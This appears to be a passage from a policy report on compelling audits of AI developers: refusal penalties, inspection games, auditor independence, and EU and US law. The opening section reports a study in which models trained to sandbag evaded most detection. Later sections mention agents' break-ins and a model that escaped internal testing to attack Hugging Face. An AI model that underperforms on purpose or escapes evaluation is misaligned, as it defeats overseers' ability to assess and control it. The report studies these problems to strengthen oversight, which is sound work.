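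The blue team had 160 person-hours. It first read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model it cleared was sandbagging. Probes of internal activity worked better than reading transcripts, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

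The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could train the models. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Training on examples from other tests did not work reliably.

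Taylor and colleagues warn against reading these results as general detection rates. They had one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, and the red team trained them directly to underperform, much as a dishonest developer might before an audit. A model that began sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch if it reasoned about its plan in writing, or harder if it resisted the training. Sandbagging could also arise by accident, for example when a developer tries to erase a dangerous skill but only suppresses it.

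An auditor who wants to know how much a model could help with a cyberattack can train it on a few correct solutions and use the higher score, without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. An outside auditor can do it only if the developer permits training, which black-box access does not include. The auditor also needs at least one correct solution, and there may be none for an attack that no human expert has worked out.

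## Penalties for refusing or obstructing an inspection

A developer with something to hide will let an auditor train its model or read its logs only if refusing would harm the developer more than complying.

### What a refusal has to cost

Suppose a developer has broken a rule and an inspection would reveal this with probability d. The penalty for the violation is F, and the inspection costs the developer c in fees and staff time. Refusing costs R, which includes any fine for refusing as well as lost licences, contracts or insurance cover. The developer lets the inspectors in only if

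R > dF + c

Suppose a developer has committed a violation that carries a €100 million penalty, an inspection has a 60% chance of detecting it, and the audit would cost the developer €1 million. Allowing the inspection then has an expected cost of €61 million, so refusal must cost more than that to deter the developer. If the fine for refusing were only €10 million, the developer would be better off paying it to keep the inspectors out.

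The rule implies that better audits and heavier penalties for violations both make refusing more attractive unless the cost of refusing also rises. If the inspectors improved enough to catch 90% of violators, refusal would have to cost more than €91 million.

Other sources of evidence lower the penalty needed to deter refusal. If there is a 20% chance that a whistleblower exposes the violation even after a refusal, compared with a 60% chance of detection if the developer allows the inspection, a refusal penalty of just over €41 million is enough.

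The threshold is much lower for an honest developer. If inspectors wrongly accuse it 2% of the time, accepting an inspection costs it €3 million on average. Any refusal penalty between €3 million and €61 million would therefore lead honest developers to accept and violators to refuse. Inspectors still could not inspect the violators, but a refusal would be strong evidence of a violation, provided that every honest developer's costs were this low.

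A developer can also accept an inspection and then obstruct it. Suppose that withholding some logs cuts the chance of detection from 60% to 20%, which saves a violator €40 million on average. If the auditor notices the missing logs only half the time, the penalty for withholding them must exceed €80 million to deter this. That is higher than the penalty needed for open refusal, which the auditor always notices.

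### How often to inspect

Getting inspectors in is useful mainly if the prospect of their visit deters violations. Suppose a violation is worth €12 million to the developer, which keeps this profit even if caught. The developer expects an inspection with probability p. Honest developers bear the audit cost too, so it drops out of the comparison, and the violation does not pay if

p × dF > 12

Since dF is €60 million, inspecting slightly more than one developer in five is enough.

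This holds only if violators accept inspection. If refusing is cheaper, a violator refuses and loses only R. That is just R − c more than an inspection costs an honest developer, so the regulator has to inspect more often.

| Cost of refusing | What a violator does when selected | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | Refuses | No rate is high enough |
| €16 million | Refuses | Over 80% |
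| €31 million | Refuses | Over 40% |
| More than €61 million | Lets the inspectors in | Over 20% |

A cap on penalties has a similar effect. If the law limits the penalty for the violation to €30 million, the regulator must inspect two developers in three to deter it. With a cap below €20 million, even constant inspection does not deter the violation, because the expected penalty is less than the profit. Bankruptcy also limits how much small companies can pay. If the profit is confiscated on top of a €15 million fine, the regulator could again deter the violation by inspecting about three developers in four.

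The calculation also assumes that the regulator will keep inspecting once everyone complies. A regulator that decides each year whether to inspect may stop, because inspecting compliant companies costs money and finds no violations. But if it stops, violations become profitable again. Economists model this as an inspection game, in which the equilibrium includes some inspections and some violations.

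Suppose an inspection costs the regulator €1.2 million, has a 60% chance of catching a violator, and the regulator values each catch at €20 million. Inspecting is worthwhile only if at least 10% of developers are violating, because 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects 20% of developers and 10% of developers violate. Doubling the penalty to €200 million would halve inspections but leave violations at 10%, unless the regulator values a catch more when the fine is larger. If the law instead kept the penalty at €100 million and required the regulator to inspect slightly more than 20% of developers, the regulator would spend about the same as before and, in the model, no developers would violate.

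### Setting and announcing the inspection rate

Three papers from 2026 examine what a regulator gains by committing itself in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers an agency that pays benefits or grants credit based on what applicants report about themselves. In its example, an applicant with a low entitlement receives 1 for an honest claim and 2 for a false high claim, and the fine for a false claim is 4. Lying gains 1, so the agency must audit more than a quarter of high claims to deter it. Raising the audit rate from just below a quarter to just above it switches everyone from lying to honesty.

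A small audit budget can fail to deter anyone from lying. With 1,000 applicants and money for at most 250 audits, everyone lying is an equilibrium however the agency allocates its audits, because so many false claims spread the audits too thin. Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty lets the agency cut audits in proportion without changing anyone's behaviour. Under fairly mild assumptions about the penalties, an agency that adjusts its audit rates to the pattern of claims does no better than one with fixed rates.

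These results come from a model in which nobody can refuse an audit and an audit always exposes a lie. A regulator of AI developers would have to divide by the chance of detection and also satisfy the refusal condition.

Should the regulator tell developers how much it plans to inspect? Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, study this for operators that must remove a person's data from a trained model on request. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the operator is tempted to do it badly. The auditor runs m tests, and the chance that at least one exposes poor removal is roughly

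1 − e^(−mε)

where ε measures how much influence the data may still have. With ε at 0.5, two tests would catch the operator 63% of the time and four tests 86%.

An auditor can influence an operator by announcing how many tests it will run. If the number is secret, changing it does not affect the operator's behavior, so the auditor runs only as many tests as the expected fines justify. Lin and colleagues prove that announcing the number always leaves the auditor better off by its own measure, which counts income from fines as well as compliance. But if the auditor gives enough weight to income, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and operators remove data less thoroughly. A regulator that keeps the fines it collects should therefore probably not set its own inspection rate.

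This is consistent with Burnat and Davidson's finding that auditors should hide their dates, because a regulator can announce that it will inspect one developer in five each year without saying which ones or when. Lin and colleagues also find that higher fines bring diminishing returns, because the operator loses more accuracy with each further step towards complete removal. They calibrated their simulations on a small classifier of handwritten digits, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

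The drawback of committing to a fixed quota of inspections is that the inspector cannot follow a hunch. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of supervising accountants in the United States. Under peer review, a fellow accountant uses professional judgement to decide afterwards which audits to check. Since 2002, a public board has inspected the auditors of listed companies. The paper models this board as a checker that commits to a level of checking in advance but has no private information.

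A checker that hasn't committed in advance checks too little, because most clean audit reports are correct and checking them seems wasteful. Auditors foresee this and take less care. As an illustration, suppose half of all projects are bad and the auditor's and checker's incentives both have a strength of 0.8 on the model's scale of 0 to 1. In the model, an uninformed checker that decides afterwards checks clean reports with an intensity of 37%, and 27% of all projects are bad ones that go undetected. Committing in advance raises the intensity to 48% and cuts these failures to 21%. But a checker that could always tell which reports were wrong would cut them to 7% without any commitment.

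Gao and colleagues favour leaving inspections to the checker's judgement only when the checker has good enough information, and they find that higher checking costs strengthen the case for committing to inspections in advance. AI regulators face high checking costs and so far know little about what goes on inside developers. Both are reasons for a fixed programme of inspections, perhaps with some visits reserved for following up tip-offs.

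### Rules that already punish refusal

Sport has the simplest rule. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who evades a test, or refuses one without compelling justification, commits a doping violation. The standard ban is four years, the same as for deliberately taking a serious banned substance, so R equals F in the refusal condition. A guilty athlete is therefore better off taking the test, which might not detect the doping. With the figures used above, a developer under this rule would lose €100 million by refusing an inspection and €61 million on average by accepting one.

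The rule's effect on how many athletes take the test is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many would refuse without it. Drink-driving laws offer slightly better evidence. In England and Wales, a driver who fails to give a breath specimen for analysis without a reasonable excuse faces the same maximum punishment as a drunk driver, including up to six months in prison. Penalties vary more among American states. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the US Supreme Court noted that drivers have a reason to refuse when the penalty for refusing is lower than the one they fear for drunk driving. It cited government figures showing that more than a fifth of drivers asked to take a test in 2011 refused. The rate was 21% in North Dakota, which had not yet made refusal a crime, and 12% in Minnesota, which had. This difference fits the refusal condition, though the two states may differ in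 many other ways.

When the US Department of Commerce investigates whether a foreign company sells goods at unfairly low prices, the evidence is mostly abroad and the department cannot search the company's offices. If the company does not cooperate to the best of its ability, the department may base its decision on the available facts that are worst for the company, and can set a very high import duty as a result. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw this kind of adverse inference. The high duties follow directly from the rule, so they do not by themselves show that it makes companies cooperate.

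An adverse inference needs only one official to act on it, whereas unravelling depends on customers noticing a developer's silence. An AI regulator could presume that an untested model can help with cyberattacks and require the safeguards that such a model would need. A developer whose model is harmless could avoid the expense of those safeguards by allowing the test. A developer whose model is dangerous would have little incentive to allow it, because the test would lead to the same safeguards, so the regulator would also need to fine developers who refuse.

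### Choosing a lenient auditor

An operator that can choose its auditor can weaken an inspection without refusing it. If a strict auditor detects 60% of violations and a lenient one detects 10%, a violator that hires the lenient one cuts its expected penalty from €60 million to €10 million. That is less than the €12 million it gains from the violation, so even compulsory yearly audits would not deter it.

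The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to file yearly reports from outside auditors, whom they choose and pay. Control plants that disclosed their payments reported an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

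Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator over two years. Of 473 plants, they randomly assigned about half to a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
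- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched these back-checks.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while back-checks in both groups found that 59% did.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
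|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Plants that filed no audit, first year | 26% | 30% |
| Plants that filed no audit, second year | 36% | 30% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

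Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

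Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. The parts also seem to depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and an auditor who is checked still has a reason to be lenient if they need the plant's business next year.

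The last two rows of the table show that between a quarter and just over a third of plants in both groups filed no audit, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. These plants did not file even though the law allowed the regulator to close them and cut off their water and electricity. They usually claimed that the requirement did not apply to them, and some were right or had closed.

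Gujarat made the change permanent in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines required random assignment, and Harvard's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* adds that they required checks on auditors' work. The regulator also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The regulator's decision to keep the reform is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the effects lasted.

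AI developers could pay into a similar fund. If auditors were assigned to developers, they would not have to worry that a harsh report might lose them access to a developer's next model. Because there are so few qualified auditors, they would have to be assigned within their specialities, as an expert on biological weapons cannot stand in for one on network security. Back-checks might work better than they did in Gujarat, because a saved version of a model does not change, while a factory's emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a typical back-check. A second team could therefore repeat a fifth of the tests under nearly identical conditions.

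### Honest parties with good reasons to refuse

A heavy refusal penalty also falls on developers that have done nothing wrong. Suppose an honest developer believes its model weights could be stolen if it let inspectors copy them, and values this risk at €80 million. If the penalty for refusing is €65 million, the developer would rather pay it, and the regulator would fine an innocent company and learn nothing about its model.

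The first remedy is to make the inspection less burdensome. If the inspectors work on the premises and copy nothing, the developer's cost might fall from €80 million to €5 million, and the developer would let them in. Lowering this cost, c, also reduces the penalty needed to deter violators from refusing, because they weigh it too. A regulator that demands more access than it needs therefore has to threaten all developers with larger fines.

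Existing rules also allow excuses. A British driver who cannot give a breath sample for medical reasons can give blood or urine instead. This is similar to offering a developer another auditor or a secure room. In *Birchfield*, the US Supreme Court ruled that states can make it a crime to refuse a breath test, but not to refuse a blood test unless police have a warrant, because taking blood is more intrusive. A regulator could likewise fine a developer automatically for refusing black-box tests but need an independent ruling before punishing it for withholding model weights.

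A doping case suggests that an operator who disputes an inspection should let the inspectors keep the evidence while the dispute is settled. In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang stopped testers from leaving with his blood sample because he doubted their credentials. Swimming's disciplinary panel accepted his argument, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected it, reasoning that he could have let them keep the sample and disputed their credentials afterwards. A Swiss court annulled that ruling over an arbitrator's apparent bias, but a second arbitration panel also found against him and banned him for four years and three months.

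Complying first and objecting later works for a blood sample, which can stay sealed during the dispute, but not for a trade secret, because an auditor who has seen it cannot forget it if the developer wins. AI developers could seal the disputed logs and a copy of the model on their own premises, locked by a neutral third party, until an arbitrator decides. A violator could not then use the delay to alter the evidence, and an honest developer would not have to reveal its secrets before the ruling.

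Arbitrators will sometimes accept false excuses and reject valid ones. If they accept 30% of violators' false excuses, the fine for an unexcused refusal must rise from €61 million to about €87 million to have the same effect. If they also reject one valid excuse in ten, an honest developer that refuses for a good reason faces an average cost of nearly €9 million. That cost is serious, and it is a reason to spend money on competent arbitrators before raising the fine.

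## Government powers to audit and evaluate AI developers

A fine for refusing an inspection does not deter a company that can decide for itself whether the law covers it. New York City requires audits of hiring software but largely lets employers make that decision, and city officials often cannot tell who has broken the law. The European Union has much stronger powers over AI developers, but by early November 2026 it had used them only to request information. The US Congress has not passed the bill that would require outside audits of the largest developers, and the Constitution limits how inspectors could enforce such a law.

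### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use software to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. It requires a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. Employers must post the results online and tell applicants about the software.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers can therefore use identical software while the law covers only one of them. An employer that wants to avoid an audit can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than a CV, and applicants cannot check whether that is true.

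In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found that only 18 employers, about 5%, had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covers. If it covers a tenth of them, 46% of the covered employers posted an audit, but if it covers half, only 9% did.

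The study calls this problem null compliance. An investigator who finds no audit cannot treat that as a violation, because the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. The employer might also have commissioned an audit and decided that publishing the results was too risky.

That last possibility could help explain why nearly all the published audits looked good. They reported that the tool selected each group at more than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, the level US officials use as a rough test for discrimination. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but publishing a bad result could help someone sue under other laws. The city's penalty is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year each. A discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer might hide a bad audit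 even if it expected to pay the fine.

Few employers had reason to expect it, because the city relied on complaints and people rarely complain about a tool they have never heard of. Britain's data protection regulator at least knew which companies had turned down its free audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department responsible. The 17 are only potential violations, but the city had evidently missed problems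 in audits that companies had posted on their own websites.

The Comptroller also ran into null compliance. According to a statement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews should help because the city can ask recruiters how they use a score, but it still has to find the employers that disclosed nothing.

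Even if every employer complied, most would not control the evidence needed for the audits they must arrange. They rent their tools from software companies that the city does not regulate, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the training data or the inner workings of the tools.

### What the European Union can demand

A measurable threshold makes it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks, and stricter rules for those with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model itself, so the developer does not make the final decision.

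The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model by technical means, "including source code".

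A draft of the detailed rules went further and would let the Commission ask for model weights, internal access and access to the computers that host the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. An auditor with all of these could do the tests that Casper and colleagues want. The Commission would appoint the evaluator, so the developer could not choose a lenient one.

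According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its direct supervision. These include products that a developer builds on its own model. Article 92, which covers access to the model itself, contains no provision for interviews. The Office might therefore be able to question an engineer about a company's chatbot more easily than about the underlying model.

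Under Article 101, a developer that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's other rules for these models, so the fine for refusing an evaluation could in principle be as large as the fine for the worst violation it might find. This is roughly what the refusal-penalty condition requires. But the Commission sets each fine according to the gravity and duration of the offence, and no precedent shows how seriously it would treat a refusal. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which is probably a greater threat to a company that expects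 large European sales.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Mondaq reports that in one set, the Office asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts of their agents' summer break-ins insufficient. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible.

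Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, even a heavy fine for false answers would not produce a complete list of incidents, and the Office would have to examine logs itself or send experts to do it. Virkkunen said that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations could follow. By then, there was no public sign of a compelled evaluation under Article 92.

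She also described testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. But Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and simulate attacks on them, does not say that outsiders must do it. The commitment to use independent evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice and has exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that its own tests are enough.

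A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this a central question for the case, because the attack on Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

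Some legal experts disagree with the Commission's reading, and a court may have to decide. Even if the Commission wins, it would have power over an unreleased model only after something has gone wrong, and that includes the internal models that outside audits are most likely to miss. A developer that refused to answer questions about those models might have a reasonable legal argument, so its refusal would not be strong evidence that it had something to hide.

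### American state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will assess developers and publish yearly reports, but the Act does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue, compared with the EU's 3%.

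California's frontier safety law, SB 53, similarly relies on published plans and incident reports. Illinois has acted too, with SB 315.

Two other California bills deal with auditing more directly. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been optional, but a certified developer could have used it as a defence if someone sued over harm caused by its model. That defence would have made certification more valuable, including to careless developers if the private bodies were lenient. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would have helped customers judge auditors, but it would not have given auditors the right to enter a company.

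### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it uses a threshold of 10^26 calculations. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), duties would vary with developer size and include risk plans, incident reports and independent audits.

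Government-licensed private organisations would do the audits. An earlier draft, described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), required two audits a year for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have certified the auditors.

The non-profit Fathom (2026), which developed and campaigns for this model of licensed auditors, expects the auditors to compete and stresses that the government could revoke an auditor's licence if its work proved unreliable. If competition means that developers choose their own auditor, the threat of losing a licence would deter leniency only if it came with regular back-checks like those in Gujarat. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make a company fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is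 imminent.

OpenAI supports the compulsory audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is a smaller concession than it might seem, because OpenAI has already given assessors access and the law, unlike the White House Accord, would require its competitors to undergo the same audits.

The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no revised text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports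 that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By the start of December, the bill had not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that the timing and scope of any law are uncertain with a Republican president.

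### Voluntary testing by government

The US government currently tests AI models mainly by agreement with their developers. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that CAISI concentrates on national security and describes itself as the industry's main contact in government, which is an awkward role for an independent examiner. The UK AI Security Institute has skilled staff, as its sandbagging experiment showed, but it also depends on developers' consent because it has no legal power to demand a model.

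In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating an officially voluntary testing programme. Later that month, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House official who says he does not speak for OpenAI, argued that the programme had become a compulsory licensing system in practice. Its evidence was that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

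If the government can keep a model off the market, a developer cannot in practice decline a test that might persuade officials to allow it. The two cases support the essay on this point. They are weaker evidence that the government penalizes the refusal itself, because officials who feared a model might have restricted it anyway. The essay also predicted that the government would refuse every request for general release until there was a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, since both models, or close successors, later became available to the public.

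Its complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The programme was classified, and nobody outside the government, and apparently nobody inside it, knew what a developer had to do to pass. A customer who learned that officials had cleared a model would not know which risks they had tested for, or how strictly. A month before the order, Hatheway had worried that a federal review would have no consequences. The review did have serious consequences, but it still gave the public no conclusion to rely on.

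| | Whom it covers, and who decides | What the operator must open | Who examines it | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers whose hiring tools carry enough weight; the employer decides | A yearly bias audit, posted online | An auditor the employer hires | $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; the Commission can designate those with systemic risk | Documents, then the model and its source code | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
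| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above thresholds for computing and revenue | A safety framework and incident reports | A state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, not yet law | Developers above a computing threshold, with duties that depend on size | Risk plans, incident reports and an audit | Private auditors with a federal licence | None unless Congress passes it |
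| CAISI agreements | Developers that choose to sign | Whatever the agreement says | CAISI | No fixed penalty, but possibly a blocked release |

### Compulsion after an accident

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence even when no inspector has a right to enter, provided someone has grounds to sue. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged losses of control could produce evidence that the company's agreements with assessors do not cover. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. The federal rules also let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" relevant material, including electronic records, and California has similar rules. A state's expert could ask to test the model involved in an incident, though a judge might limit how the testing is done.

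OpenAI can restrict which employees Apollo talks to, but it could not stop a court from ordering a relevant engineer to testify. If a company disobeys an order to hand over evidence, the judge can draw an adverse inference and treat the disputed facts as proven.

Lawsuits have limits as a way to inspect AI developers. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the lawyers' work, apparently by accident. Courts also often keep technical evidence confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone reaches a public conclusion. Lawsuits are better suited to explaining a known accident than to identifying a dangerous model before it causes one.

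Congressional committees can also subpoena documents and executives, but a witness who defies a subpoena faces prosecution only if the Justice Department agrees to bring the case. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats' plans for January include investigating how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

Some proposed laws would make reporting automatic after an accident, but they have the same problem with testing as the EU's Act. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or stopped, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face might therefore have fallen outside the bill, because it involved an unreleased model under test.

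### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a safety inspector wanted to inspect an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to admit the inspector without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled in the owner's favor.

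The Court said in that case that an inspector can still get a warrant without evidence of a violation if a neutral plan selected the business. A regulator that picked one in five AI developers at random each year could probably meet this standard. A judge can also issue the warrant without warning the business, so the visit can still be a surprise.

Closely regulated industries have less protection against warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard because the state closely regulated junkyards. Such searches are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless searches are necessary for the rules to work, and the law limits when, where and what inspectors may search.

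AI developers would have a strong argument that *Burger* does not apply to them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police read hotel guest registers on demand and made refusal a crime. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. A government could reply that a model that can attack computer networks poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", which the Court found hotels do not. But the Court also looks for a history of detailed regulation, which AI does not have.

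The hotels won because an owner who refused the police could face arrest before any neutral person had considered the objection. A law that immediately fined an AI developer for turning inspectors away would have the same defect. Congress could avoid this by giving the developer a few days to challenge the demand before a judge, and allowing a fine only if the developer lost and still refused. The fine could then be as large as the refusal-penalty condition requires.

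A developer could delete logs within a few days. In *Patel*, the Court said that police who reasonably suspect tampering can guard a hotel register until the hearing. The same reasoning could justify sealing an AI developer's disputed evidence until the judge rules.

These limits may still apply when the auditor is private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railway companies, because federal rules required or strongly encouraged the tests. The Fourth Amendment could similarly apply to a private auditor that enters a developer's offices under the FRONTIER Act. Voluntary agreements have the practical advantage of avoiding this issue, because the developer freely invites the auditor in.

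### What trade secrets protect

Trade secrecy is a better reason for officials to keep a company's evidence confidential than for the company to withhold it from the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the government's use and disclosure of test data it had submitted. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. But Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the government could use or publish them.

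A law can require AI developers to hand over secrets if it says clearly what the government will do with those secrets. U.S. federal officials who leak trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and the EU's AI Act also binds officials and their experts to confidentiality. These rules partly address developers' worries about theft, though hackers could also steal secrets from government computers.

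Publication is riskier for a government. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal each brand's ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. A similar challenge could defeat a law that required AI developers to publish their training methods. Letting a regulator examine the methods in private and publish only its conclusion would be safer, but customers would have to trust the finding without seeing the evidence, as they already do with some of Apollo's reports.

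## Proving which model was audited and finding undeclared ones

An inspector with full legal powers can test any model a developer presents, but must also establish whether customers get that model and whether the developer has others it has not declared. Cryptography and secure hardware can now show fairly well which model produced a reply, and the cost of doing this fell sharply in 2026. They cannot reveal undeclared models, which inspectors have to find by tracking chips, records and people.

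### A fingerprint of the weights

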